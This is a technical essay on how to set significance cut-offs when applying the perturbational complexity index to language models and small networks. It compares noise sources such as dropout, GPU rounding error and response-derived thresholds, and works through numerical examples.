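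King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, offer a way to choose the size of a perturbation. They treated a layer's activity as a point that moves with each token, and set the length of every perturbation to 0.2 times the distance to the next point. The size therefore adjusts to the model, the layer and the position in the text.

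Such a pulse would still be too weak to register against most prompt baselines. If all units vary equally and activity is no more similar for neighbouring tokens than for unrelated ones, the typical step between neighbouring tokens is 1.4 standard deviations in each unit. A pulse a fifth that size would typically shift each unit by 0.28 standard deviations, or less if neighbouring tokens produce similar activity. With a cut-off of three standard deviations, hardly any unit would score 1 at the moment of the perturbation.

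Yet some of these perturbations had consistent effects on the model's output. King and colleagues perturbed middle layers of GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, drawing 300 perturbations per token from each of five families of directions. They measured how sharply the path of activity bent and how uncertain the model was about the next token. More bending reliably went with more uncertainty when the perturbation lay along the path's recent directions, but not when it lay in a random direction or in a direction in which activity varied most across the data.

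Perturbations of equal length had different consequences depending on their direction, which is a problem for any cut-off based on size alone. The consequences also depended on the layer, as perturbations along the path in Pythia-2.8B scrambled the ranking of possible next tokens in the late layers but left it largely intact in the middle layers.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, used stronger perturbations and followed them through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They built a direction for a concept such as "origami" by subtracting the model's average activity for unrelated words from its activity for that word. They added this direction to the activity at chosen tokens and compared the result with an undisturbed run. The difference along the injected direction shrank exponentially over later layers, and the two runs' overall activity grew more similar in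 direction.

If the time steps of the matrix are layers, this fading suggests a block of 1s shortly after the injection, followed by 0s, which would compress well and score low. But the measurements don't establish that the whole response fades. The first measurement misses any part of the effect that later layers have shifted to other directions. Jaca and colleagues measured the total size of the difference in another model and found that it grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle and shrank only near the end.

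The growing similarity between the runs is also ambiguous, because it depends on the size of the ordinary activity. Hahami and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. If the ordinary activity has a length of 10 and the perturbation adds 3 at a right angle to it, the similarity is 0.96. If the activity grows to 100 while the difference remains 3, the similarity rises to 0.9996, even though the effect is the same size. A prompt baseline computed for each layer can also be affected by the size of the ordinary activity. If variation across texts grows with that activity, the cut-off rises, and the score for an unchanged effect can drop from 1 to 0.

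The scale of activity also complicates comparisons between injection sites. Hahami and colleagues asked the model which of ten sentences contained the injection, and it answered correctly up to 88% of the time when they injected at layer 2. From layer 11 onwards, accuracy was at or below the chance level of 10%. They attribute this to the perturbation fading and to having few layers left to process it. But they used the same absolute strengths at every layer, so the injection was relatively weaker in layers with larger activity. Scaling the injection to the model's own steps, as King and colleagues did, would show how much this contributed to the drop in accuracy.

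### Comparing with other perturbations

An experimenter can also use other perturbations as the baseline, which avoids having to choose a set of texts. Chan and colleagues tested an attack that replaces tokens with ones chosen to make the text as improbable as possible for the model. As a control, they put random tokens in the same positions. At a 30% replacement rate, GPT-2's perplexity was about 12 times as high under the attack as with random tokens. The attack was more disruptive than the control in all six models, so the number and positions of the replaced tokens don't fully explain its effect.

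Hahami and colleagues used a similar control to overturn an apparent result. When they asked the model whether it had detected an injection, its adjusted accuracy reached 97%. But the same injections shifted its answers towards "yes" on questions where the answer was obviously "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The two shifts were almost identical (3.19 and 3.22 on a logarithmic scale), so the model's accuracy was not evidence of detection.

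For PCI, the equivalent would be to inject many random vectors of the same length at the same place and set each unit's cut-off at the 99th percentile of their effects. This would show whether a particular direction has unusually large effects. But it wouldn't work as a general score for the network's response to a pulse, because a typical random pulse would by construction exceed the cut-off in only about 1% of entries, however complex its effects were.

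### Perturbation tests for machine consciousness

Some frameworks for assessing consciousness in AI include a perturbation test that has little in common with PCI. *Triangulating Evidence for Machine Consciousness Claims* (Hughes and Nguyen, 2026) introduces the Triangulated Consciousness Assessment Stack (TCAS), which combines evidence from behaviour, internal mechanisms, perturbations and human observers. When a model's internals are inaccessible, the perturbations are changes in temperature, a shortened context, a change in how the prompt frames the model, and an instruction to contradict its earlier account of itself.

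Hughes and Nguyen tried the behavioural and perturbation parts on GPT-5.2 Pro in February 2026. They asked each question in five paraphrases, had an automated judge score the answers from 0 to 1, and subtracted 0.7 times the standard deviation from the average score. Variation across paraphrases therefore lowers the score instead of setting a cut-off. The model failed all four perturbation tests, and three of the results met the criteria for an inversion, such as a drop of more than 0.15 in a score that should have stayed stable.

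That limit of 0.15 is only slightly larger than the standard deviation across paraphrases, which was 0.14 for two of the three questions. Averages of five answers vary less than single answers, so the limit isn't unreasonable, but it was not derived from the measured variation. The judge was also GPT-5.2 Pro, so it may have shared the biases of the model it was scoring. Hughes and Nguyen gave no estimate of the probability of consciousness because they had not run the part that controls for human observers' impressions. TCAS in this form uses only the model's text, so it provides no activity from which to build a binary response matrix.

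*Beyond mimicry* (Niazi, 2026) proposes a four-part battery of tests for artificial systems that includes perturbational complexity. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* computes a score, but for small trained agents rather than transformers. No published study appears to have applied the full PCI procedure, including its significance test, to a transformer. Language models therefore have no established score, and there is no evidence yet on how much that score would change with a different set of prompts.

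## Dropout and rounding error as sources of noise

Digital networks may already contain two kinds of randomness that don't depend on the choice of input, dropout and rounding error. Dropout is a training method that silences random units. Rounding error arises because computers store numbers with limited digits, and it can change with the hardware. An experimenter could build a baseline from either one without inventing a source of noise.

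### Dropout in training and at run time

During training, dropout sets each unit's activity to zero with probability p, the drop rate. It multiplies the remaining activities by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average total the same. Each training example gets a new random pattern of zeroed units, called a mask. Dropout is meant to prevent overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training data instead of learning patterns that hold elsewhere. Developers normally switch dropout off after training, which makes the network deterministic again.

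Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on during prediction. Their method passes the same input through the network many times with different masks, then uses the average output as the prediction and the variance to estimate its uncertainty. They argued that this approximates Bayesian inference, which weighs many possible settings of the network by how well each fits the data. In one demonstration, they trained networks on carbon dioxide measurements from Hawaii and tested them on a point far outside the data. The predicted value was senseless with dropout on or off, but only the network with dropout on indicated uncertainty, through the wide spread between runs.

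The method, known as Monte Carlo dropout, is still used because it is simple and needs little computation. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) applied it to light from astronomical objects and got the best accuracy with drop rates between 8% and 18%. But its theoretical basis has weakened. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) found that it gave the true model a probability of zero on test problems with a known exact answer. *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) trained small networks on data with a gap in the middle. The uncertainty estimates from two standard Bayesian methods rose inside the gap, as they should, while the variance from dropout stayed about the same everywhere.

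A PCI baseline doesn't have to measure uncertainty correctly, so these results don't rule out using dropout. But they do rule out justifying a dropout-based cut-off on the grounds that it reflects the network's uncertainty.

### How much noise dropout makes

Suppose a unit adds up the activities a₁, a₂, … of other units, each multiplied by a weight:

y = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

Dropout multiplies each activity by a random number m, which is 0 with probability p and 1/(1 − p) otherwise. The mean of m is 1. The mean of m² is (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p)², or 1/(1 − p). The variance of m is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean:

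1/(1 − p) − 1 = p/(1 − p).

*Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015) uses the same figure to replace dropout with bell-curve noise of equal size. Since the masks of different units are independent, their contributions to the variance of y add up:

Var(y) = p/(1 − p) × [(w₁a₁)² + (w₂a₂)² + …].

If four inputs have activities 2, 1, 0.5 and 0 and weights 1, 2, −2 and 3, their products are 2, 2, −1 and 0. Without dropout, y is therefore 3, and the squared products add up to 9. At a drop rate of 0.1, p/(1 − p) is 1/9, so the variance and standard deviation of y are both 1. The standard deviation rises to 1.5 at a drop rate of 0.2 and to 3 at 0.5. The fourth input has the largest weight but adds no noise because its activity is already 0.

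The noise therefore grows with activity, and so does the cut-off. With a drop rate of 0.1, a cut-off of three standard deviations is 3, so a perturbation that changes y by 4 scores 1. If all four activities double, the cut-off rises to 6 and the same change scores 0.

This would be reasonable if an effect mattered only in proportion to the activity around it, but the formula uses the size of that activity rather than how much it varies. For example, a fifth input that always contributes 30 carries no information, yet it raises the standard deviation from 1 to about 10 and hides almost any response in that unit.

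If a network is inactive before the pulse, the cut-off is too low instead. When the four-unit chain receives no input, all its units are at zero before the pulse. Dropout has no effect on them, so the baseline has no variance and the cut-off is zero again.

### A new mask at every step or one per run

PCI follows a response over many time steps, so the experimenter has to decide how long each mask lasts.

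Drawing a new mask at every step makes the activity fluctuate, as it does in a brain. Each mask multiplies the difference between the perturbed run and its twin, so this noise doesn't cancel when the two runs share random numbers, unlike noise added to the states of a linear network. In the chain with a drop rate of 0.1, the first mask silences the pulsed unit in a tenth of the runs, which removes the whole response in those runs. In the other runs, the response at step 1 is 0.556 in each of the first two units instead of 0.5. Over many runs, the average still equals the exact response, because masks at different steps are independent and each has a mean of 1.

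If one dropout mask lasts for the whole run, each run uses a deterministic network with some units missing. Without dropout, a steady input of 0.5 at unit 0 would bring every unit in the chain to an activity of 1. With a fixed mask, the activity settles at other values and stays constant until the pulse. The bootstrap used for human recordings would shuffle identical numbers and return a cut-off of zero, so the experimenter would have to use the variation between runs instead.

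A fixed mask also distorts the average response of a network with feedback. Unit 0 is kept in 90% of runs, but in those runs the rescaling multiplies its activity by 1/0.9 at every step. By step 7 its average response is 0.0147, compared with 0.0078 without dropout. Feedforward networks avoid this repeated rescaling because a signal passes through each unit only once.

New masks are therefore closer to the human baseline. Using one mask per run is suited to testing whether the response depends on a few particular units.

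### Most large language models train without dropout

Dropout was common in early transformers but is now unusual in large language models. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, explain that these models are typically trained with only one pass through the data, which leaves little opportunity to overfit. They trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters with different amounts of dropout, and the models trained without it did better on language tasks.

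Smaller models trained on repeated data are more likely to use dropout. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) used attention dropout at a rate of 0.1 in models with 130 million parameters, which were trained for ten passes over their data. It removed dropout for models with 350 million parameters, which were trained for one pass.

At least one very large model is an exception. In its technical report on MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) describes training a trillion-parameter base model with a dropout rate of 0.15 at the output of each layer. The company calls such high dropout nonstandard but found that it improved performance. This may still fit the overfitting explanation. Although the training run was about as long as one pass through the whole collection, about three quarters of the training text came from sources that were used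 more than twice on average.

Some developers drop whole layers instead of single units. According to *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026), it is an open question whether large models should use this variant.

### Dropout as damage

Turning on dropout in a network trained without it removes units that the rest of the network has always had available. The resulting variation shows how the network behaves when damaged and has no counterpart in its ordinary operation.

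Dropout at inference can reduce accuracy even in types of network that are usually trained with it. Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, ran 19 small transformers 100 times each, with new dropout masks each time. At a drop rate of 0.1, a common training value, accuracy fell in ten of them. The largest fall was from 73.5% to 49.7%, which is no better than guessing on questions with two equally common answers.

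Larger models may tolerate more dropout. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters, none of which was trained with dropout, according to their documentation. They applied dropout in every layer, but only at the tokens of one short sentence. The models still answered easy questions about the text with at least 95% accuracy at drop rates up to 0.46 to 0.86, depending on the model. A PCI baseline would need dropout at every token, so the tolerable rate would probably be much lower.

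The same experiments show that dropout can affect a model without making it fail. When Fornasiere and colleagues applied dropout to one of two sentences and asked the model which one, every model reached about 80% accuracy or more once the dropout rate was high enough. Most models reached this accuracy at rates that left their answers to the easy questions intact. Good performance on a task therefore doesn't guarantee that the noisy network is working as usual.

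Multiplying a network's weights by Gaussian noise is a better way to damage it gradually than dropout, whose effects come in jumps and don't always grow with the drop rate. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) uses Gaussian noise for this reason.

No one appears to have proposed dropout as a baseline for PCI. It would be easiest to defend for a network trained with dropout, using the same drop rate as in training and a new mask at every step. For most current language models, dropout is another form of injected noise, whose size depends on activity in a way nobody chose for this purpose.

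### Why the order of addition matters

Rounding error occurs whenever a digital network runs. Computers store most of a network's numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of binary digits. Language models often use BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps seven binary digits after the leading digit. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.0078 apart, and the computer rounds anything between them to one or the other.

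Rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just large enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also gives 1. With 32-bit numbers (FP32), both orders of this sum give the same result.

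Each unit in a language model may add up thousands of products. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most of these models, splits such a sum into parts and combines them. Yuan and colleagues attribute changes in the order of addition to the timing of parallel calculations. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) quotes and rejects this explanation. In its test, multiplying the same two large matrices in parallel on one GPU gave identical results all 1,000 times.

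According to Thinking Machines, the main cause of differences between runs of the same prompt on a shared server is batch size, the number of requests the GPU processes together. The software splits its sums differently for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which a user can't control. But an experimenter who runs a model alone, with the same software, GPU and batch size, should normally get identical activity each time from the same prompt.

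Rounding error also depends on the type of GPU. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that the software chooses different calculation routines for different chips, and that the chips' specialized circuits round differently. They also found variation that was not caused by the GPUs. One model's standard prompt format included the current date, so runs on either side of midnight received different text. As a result, up to 37.6% of answers differed between GPUs when they would otherwise have agreed.

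### How large rounding differences are

A rounding difference can change the words a model writes when two tokens are almost equally probable. Thinking Machines asked a 235-billion-parameter model 1,000 times to describe the physicist Richard Feynman. The model produced 80 different answers, even at a temperature of 0, which rules out random token choices. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers made the order of addition independent of the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, this fix increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

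Yuan and colleagues compared number formats by running the same models on 12 set-ups, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table shows how much the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model varied on a mathematics competition.

| Format | Binary digits after the first | Gap just above 1 | Standard deviation of accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0078 | 9.15 points |
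| FP16 | 10 | 0.00098 | 5.74 points |
| FP32 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0 |

The competition has only 30 problems, so 9 points is about three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the token sequences differed between set-ups for more than 90% of problems in BF16 and for 2.2% in FP32.

Token changes are a crude measure, because most rounding differences don't change any token. Cooper and colleagues measured the differences directly by comparing the gap between the scores of the two leading candidates for each token across three types of GPU. The median shift in BF16 was 0.063 on a natural-logarithm scale, enough to change the ratio of the two probabilities by about 6.5%. With 32-bit arithmetic, the median was between 0.00002 and 0.00004, roughly 2,000 to 3,500 times smaller.

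They then fixed the order of addition in the network's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic. Two of the GPU types now gave exactly the same gap at 98.4% of positions. The third type still differed, by a median of about 0.000008, because other parts of the calculation still used different routines.

On a single GPU, there was little variation even without the fix. When only the mix of requests in the batch changed, the gap in BF16 was exactly the same at 95% to 99% of positions.

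### Rounding as a baseline

A rounding baseline has the advantage of leaving the network unchanged. Rounding error is the only noise when a network without random steps runs normally. It also sets the smallest effect that an experimenter can measure reliably. If moving the model to another GPU changes a unit's activity by 0.01, a response of 0.001 in that unit may be due to the hardware.

Rounding can remove the tiny effects that make a cut-off of zero unworkable. If a unit's activity is 1 and a perturbation should add one ten-billionth, BF16 and FP32 both still store 1, so the difference between the two runs is exactly zero. But if the activity is 0, both formats can store one ten-billionth, and the effect scores 1. As with dropout, rounding can hide larger effects when the activity is larger.

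The main problem is that the rounding baseline depends on how the computer stores and adds numbers, which the experimenter can change without changing the model's weights. Suppose rounding differences in the four-unit chain have a standard deviation of 0.05 in BF16 and 0.00002 in FP32. Cooper and colleagues found differences of about these sizes, although they measured token scores, not unit activity. With a cut-off of four standard deviations, the chain would score as follows.

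| Arithmetic | Cut-off | Entries at 1 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BF16 | 0.2 | 16 | 1.09 |
| FP32 | 0.00008 | 26 | 1.35 |
| Fixed order of addition | 0 | 26 | 1.35 |

In FP32 the cut-off is too small to exclude any of the chain's nonzero responses, so the matrix shows only the wiring. More precise arithmetic therefore makes the baseline less useful, and if the computation is perfectly reproducible there is no baseline at all. Better equipment can also reduce noise in brain recordings, but the brain's own activity still varies from trial to trial.

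A single model can also mix number formats. Microsoft AI trained its trillion-parameter model with 8-bit numbers for many multiplications and 32-bit numbers for the running total that passes from layer to layer. If an experimenter ran the model the same way, the rounding noise in a unit's recorded activity would depend partly on where in the calculation they recorded it.

Collecting the baseline would also be awkward. The human procedure uses hundreds of shuffled samples to find the 99th percentile, while Yuan and colleagues had only 12 set-ups. Those set-ups were chosen deliberately, not drawn at random, so a percentile computed from them would reflect which GPUs the experimenter picked. An experimenter could get more samples by randomly shuffling the order of addition, but that would be another way of injecting noise.

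Rounding error is more useful for setting a lower limit on a cut-off chosen for other reasons. An experimenter can run the undisturbed model on several GPUs and at several batch sizes, record the largest difference between runs for each unit, and keep the cut-off well above it. The 1s in the matrix should then stay nearly the same on different hardware, except where a response is close to the cut-off.

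The experimenter must also run the twins under identical conditions, including batch size. Cooper and colleagues found that changing the batch size can alter results even in 32-bit arithmetic. If the experimenter saves time by running the undisturbed network alone and a hundred perturbed copies in one batch, the twins could differ before the perturbation. A cut-off near zero would mark these differences as 1s, and the network could get a high score without responding to the pulse.

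## Cut-offs taken from the response itself

An experimenter who doesn't want to take noise from another source can calculate the cut-off from the response itself, for example by marking every value above the response's average. Some published measures of brain complexity work this way, and they can give a score even when the baseline is completely flat. But most of these rules ignore the response's size, so a shift of one ten-billionth can score exactly as high as a shift of 1.

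### Counting transitions

The variant of PCI that Arena and colleagues used on rats is called the state-transition PCI. Its developers introduced it in 2018 to avoid the source modelling and the hundreds of shuffled averages that the original requires. It has no binary response matrix. Instead, it counts how often the response moves away from an earlier state and back again:

1. Average the trials, then use principal component analysis to rewrite the response as a set of independent patterns, each with its own time course. Keep the strongest patterns, or components, that together make up 99% of the response's strength.
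2. Drop any component whose signal-to-noise ratio, which compares its strength after the pulse with its strength before, is 1.1 or less.
3. For each remaining component y, compute the distance between every pair of moments, D(i,j) = |y(i) − y(j)|. Do this separately for the baseline and the response.
4. Choose a distance ε and call two moments similar if they are closer than ε. Go along each row of the table of distances and count the switches between similar and different. Divide the total by the square of the number of time samples to get NST(ε), the rate of state transitions.
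5. Find the ε at which transitions in the response most exceed those in the baseline. With T time samples in the response, the component's score is

ΔNST = T × max over ε of [NST_response(ε) − k × NST_baseline(ε)].

The state-transition PCI is the sum of ΔNST over all components. The constant k sets how heavily baseline transitions count against the response.

Suppose a component takes the values 0, 2, 0, 2 after the pulse and the baseline contributes nothing. With ε = 1, each of the four rows contains three switches, so NST is 12/16 and ΔNST is 4 × 12/16 = 3, which is the number of times the component switched. If it had taken the values 0, 2, 2, 2, ΔNST would be 1.

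*PCIST (Python and Matlab)*, the developers' code page on GitHub, lists the default settings. The baseline runs from 400 to 50 milliseconds before the pulse, the response window covers the 300 milliseconds after it, k is 1.2, and the program tries 100 values of ε. For electrodes inside the brain, the baseline starts 250 milliseconds before the pulse and the response window runs from 10 to 600 milliseconds after it.

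### How well it agrees with the original

The developers tested the measure on 382 sessions from 108 healthy people. Scores averaged 47.9 in wakefulness and 14.2 in deep sleep and anaesthesia. A randomly chosen conscious session outscored a randomly chosen unconscious one 99.8% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the original PCI. The two measures correlated at 0.82 across sessions. The new measure took 0.7 seconds per session, while the original took about 270.

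It also identified 45 of 49 minimally conscious patients. In the vegetative group, it gave high scores to all nine patients whom the original PCI had placed above its consciousness cut-off, and to four of the other 34. With 19 electrodes instead of 60, it still identified 44 of the 49 minimally conscious patients. In nine people with epilepsy who had electrodes inside their brains, scores fell during sleep at all 42 stimulated sites, by 46.5% on average.

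This is strong evidence that a complexity score for a brain doesn't need the original significance test, but weaker evidence that it can do without noise. The developers set k to 1.2 because that value best separated conscious from unconscious people, so the baseline's weight is fitted to human recordings. The scores also depend on averaging. In awake people they rose with the number of trials up to about 150, while in unconscious people they hardly changed.

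### What a flat baseline does

Two of the steps compare the response with activity before the pulse. In a deterministic network scored against its twin, that activity is exactly zero.

| Step | Varying baseline | Flat baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the components | Uses only the response | Works as usual |
| Drop weak components | Removes those barely stronger than before the pulse | Divides by zero, so every component that responds passes |
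| Choose ε | Avoids distances that are common in the baseline | Picks whichever ε gives the most transitions |

The program can still produce a finite score, unlike the original test with its rescaling, but it sets no minimum response size. If we divide the values 0, 2, 0, 2 by a billion, the best ε shrinks by the same factor and ΔNST is still 3.

Small ripples can also inflate the count of transitions within a single component. Suppose a component jumps to 100 once, returns to 0, and then ripples between 0 and 0.5 twenty times. In a brain with background fluctuations of about 0.5, a small ε would produce many transitions in the baseline, so the method would tend to choose a larger ε that registers only the jump. With a flat baseline, the method can choose an ε below 0.5 and count every ripple. Whether the program tests an ε that small may depend on its grid. If the grid's 100 values are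 evenly spaced from zero to the largest distance, the smallest one above zero is about 1, which is too large to register the ripples.

The developers warn that the measure also counts transitions in regular patterns, which a compression algorithm would recognize as repetition. They therefore recommend it only for short responses that die away. Many recurrent networks can settle into an endless cycle, and the score would then grow with the length of the recording even though nothing new happens.

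Users of the method have had to adjust it to the noise in their own recordings. Arena and colleagues made 16 artificial recordings from each real one by treating two stretches without a response as the baseline and the response. They raised the minimum signal-to-noise ratio to 1.8, the lowest value at which the median score of these artificial recordings was zero. With this setting, rats scored an average of 42.4 awake and 6.6 under propofol. The same calibration would be useless for a noiseless network, because two stretches of zeros score zero at any setting.

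Stikvoort, Pérez-Ordoyo and colleagues (2025) could apply the measure to simulated brains because their models' equations include noise (*Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity*). They fitted a 90-region model to each person's brain scans, then perturbed it by pushing one region at a time into oscillation. Models of people in deep sleep scored 131 on average, compared with 173 for the same people awake. In a separate set of scans, the average was 130 for models of healthy controls, 122 for minimally conscious patients and 116 for vegetative patients.

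The scores within each data set fall in the expected order, but the healthy controls in one set scored about the same as the sleepers in the other. The two sets came from different scanners and different people, so the absolute scores aren't comparable between data sets, even with a noisy baseline and the same kind of model.

### Binarizing each channel at its own mean

Researchers who record brain activity without applying a pulse have no pre-pulse period, so they need another way to set a cut-off. Schartner, Seth and colleagues (2015), in *Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced General Anaesthesia*, re-analysed recordings from an earlier study of seven volunteers before, during and after anaesthesia. They used 25 EEG channels in ten-second segments. For each channel, they computed the amplitude, which is the size of the oscillation at each moment,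 and wrote 1 whenever it was above that channel's mean. They then counted Lempel-Ziv words and divided by the count for a shuffled copy to get a score, which fell during anaesthesia.

This rule produces a mixture of 0s and 1s for any channel that isn't constant, because some of the channel's values must lie above its mean and some below. Multiplying the channel by a positive number multiplies its mean by the same number, so a response a billion times smaller produces an identical matrix.

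In the four-unit chain, the units' means are 0.249, 0.241, 0.214 and 0.159. Marking each unit's values above its own mean gives 16 ones in the same places as the cut-off of 0.2, and the same score of 1.09. The two rules agree here by coincidence. If the responses of unit 3, the last in the chain, were a million times weaker, a cut-off of 0.2 would mark nothing in its column, while the mean rule would still mark its entries at steps 4 to 7.

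The rule doesn't fix the share of 1s. A unit that responds at one of 100 time steps and is zero at the rest has a mean one hundredth of its peak, so it gets a single 1. The numbers of 1s and 0s are close to equal only when the values are spread fairly evenly around the mean.

These properties do little harm in spontaneous EEG, because every channel is always active and the electrodes record signals of broadly similar size. Schartner and colleagues note a different limitation there, which is that the score reflects only differentiation, not integration, since channels with no influence on one another can produce many different patterns. Applying the rule to the difference between a network and its twin partly avoids this problem. A unit that the perturbation doesn't affect has a difference of zero throughout and gets no 1s, so every 1 marks a real effect.

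*Assessing the state of consciousness for individual patients using complex, statistical stimuli* also applied the rule to responses. It binarized each channel's EEG response at its average amplitude in that trial, then corrected for source entropy as PCI does. If a stimulus had no effect in some trial, the patient's ongoing activity would still produce a mix of ones and zeros, and so a score. A high score therefore can't establish that there was a response.

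A cut-off based on the response's own standard deviation behaves much the same way. Sanz Perl and colleagues set their cut-off at two standard deviations of the simulated activity after each perturbation. If the activity is normally distributed, about 2% of entries exceed this cut-off, however weak the activity is. In the chain, if each unit were rescaled separately, only the pulse itself would exceed 2, giving a score of 2.34.

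### Two kinds of score under psilocybin

The original PCI and the spontaneous score can give different results for the same people. *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* compared them in 22 volunteers who took psilocybin on one day and a placebo on another. The researchers stimulated three areas of the cortex with 200 pulses each. Neither PCI nor the state-transition PCI changed significantly at any of them. Spontaneous Lempel-Ziv complexity rose significantly when the volunteers' eyes were closed (p < 0.001), but not when they were open.

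The researchers conclude that psilocybin makes ongoing activity more chaotic without changing the brain's capacity for complex causal interactions. An earlier experiment with low doses of ketamine had the same result. Psilocybin increased the power of 10–25 Hz rhythms after pulses to the motor cortex, so the stable PCI wasn't due to an unchanged response.

I find the contrast less clear than this conclusion suggests.

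The volunteers kept their eyes open during the magnetic pulses, and the overall spontaneous score didn't change significantly with eyes open either. PCI was slightly higher on average under psilocybin, so a small real increase could have gone undetected in a sample of 22 people.

The rise with eyes closed may come from a weaker alpha rhythm, a regular wave of about 10 Hz that compresses well. Closing the eyes normally strengthens this rhythm, and under placebo it lowered the spontaneous score (p < 0.0001). Psilocybin weakened the rhythm, and this drop disappeared. When the researchers corrected single-channel scores for the strength of such rhythms, most of the drug's effect on those scores disappeared.

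### Lempel-Ziv complexity and autocorrelation

Montoya and colleagues argue that much of what Lempel-Ziv complexity detects in EEG is autocorrelation, the degree to which a signal resembles a delayed copy of itself. They start with an artificial string of 0s and 1s in which both symbols are equally common. If ρ is the correlation between neighbouring symbols, each symbol differs from the one before it with probability

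q = (1 − ρ)/2.

For very long strings, the normalized Lempel-Ziv score approaches the entropy of a coin that lands 1 with probability q. This limit is 1 when ρ is 0, about 0.72 when ρ is 0.6, and about 0.17 when ρ is 0.95. The active fraction is one half in all three cases, so dividing by source entropy does not remove this effect.

They found the same inverse relationship in EEG from 51 people looking at pictures of faces, both before each picture appeared and during the response to it. It also held in a resting recording, where closing the eyes raised autocorrelation and lowered complexity. They had filtered the signals to the alpha band, which itself makes neighbouring samples similar, so the relationship may be looser in unfiltered EEG. They also caution that the two measures are not equivalent, because a single correlation between neighbouring samples does not capture longer patterns.

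A network may therefore score low only because its units change slowly. Reporting each unit's autocorrelation next to the score would show whether they do. The score is still needed because PCI also depends on how the responses of different units compare, which single-unit autocorrelations don't measure.

### Marking a fixed share of the entries

An experimenter can also fix the active fraction in advance, for example by marking the largest half of all deviations as active. *Connectome harmonic decomposition tracks the presence of disconnected consciousness during ketamine-induced unresponsiveness* similarly split each channel of spontaneous EEG at its median.

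In the chain, the 16 largest of the 32 values are at least 0.234, and the next largest is 0.164. Marking the largest half of the entries therefore gives the same matrix as a cut-off of 0.2, so it also scores 1.09. Source entropy is always 1 when half the entries are marked, so scores from matrices of the same size differ only in their word counts.

The rule makes the score independent of pulse size in a linear network, because the same entries remain the largest, but the score can still change with pulse size in a nonlinear network.

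Because the cut-off is taken from the response itself, two linear networks that respond in the same pattern get the same score, even if one transmits the pulse a million times more weakly. The experimenter should therefore also report a measure of size, such as the cut-off as a fraction of the pulse, which ranges from 0.164 to 0.234 for the chain.

Some further details need settling:

- **Whole matrix or separate units.** Marking the largest half of each unit's values, instead of the largest half overall, also gives 16 ones in the chain, but in a different arrangement with eight words and a score of 1.25.
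- **Ties.** Four of the chain's values are exactly 0.25, with 11 values above them, so no cut-off marks exactly 12 entries.
- **Exact zeros.** If a perturbation enters a language model at position 81 of a 100-token text, the causal mask keeps the first 80 positions at zero. At most a fifth of the entries can respond, and marking half would mean giving a 1 to entries where nothing happened.

An experimenter could avoid marking zeros by choosing a smaller share, but there is no obvious reason to prefer a tenth to a quarter.

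### Scoring at every cut-off

The experimenter can compute the score at every cut-off and plot it as a curve instead of defending one cut-off. This takes little extra work because the matrix changes only when the cut-off passes a recorded value. The chain has 16 different values above zero, so 16 scores describe its whole curve. For a large network, a few hundred cut-offs would normally give a good approximation.

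Curves are most useful for comparing networks. The table compares the original chain with a slow chain, in which each unit keeps 90% of its value at every step and passes on 10%.

| Cut-off | Original chain | Slow chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.002 | 1.35 | 1.44 |
| 0.05 | 1.28 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 1.09 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 1.44 | 0.77 |
| 0.6 | 2.34 | 1.25 |

The two networks' curves cross. The slow chain scores lower at every cut-off from 0.008 to 0.9, but higher between 0.001 and 0.008, so which chain is rated more complex depends on whether effects smaller than 1% of the pulse should count. If one curve were above the other at every cut-off, the order would be settled for this pulse and this way of reading the matrix.

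An experimenter can sometimes answer that without a theory of consciousness. If moving the network to another GPU changes a unit's activity by 0.01, cut-offs below 0.01 are unreliable, and the slow chain scores lower or the same over the whole remaining range. If the curves crossed at 0.3 instead, rounding error would not settle the order, and the experimenter would have to report that it depends on the cut-off or find an independent reason to prefer one side of the crossing.

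Curves can also cross just because two networks have values on different scales. For example, doubling the original chain's values stretches its curve to twice the width. The stretched curve is higher than the original at a cut-off of 0.2 (1.31 against 1.09) but lower at 0.4 (1.09 against 1.44), even though the responses have the same pattern.

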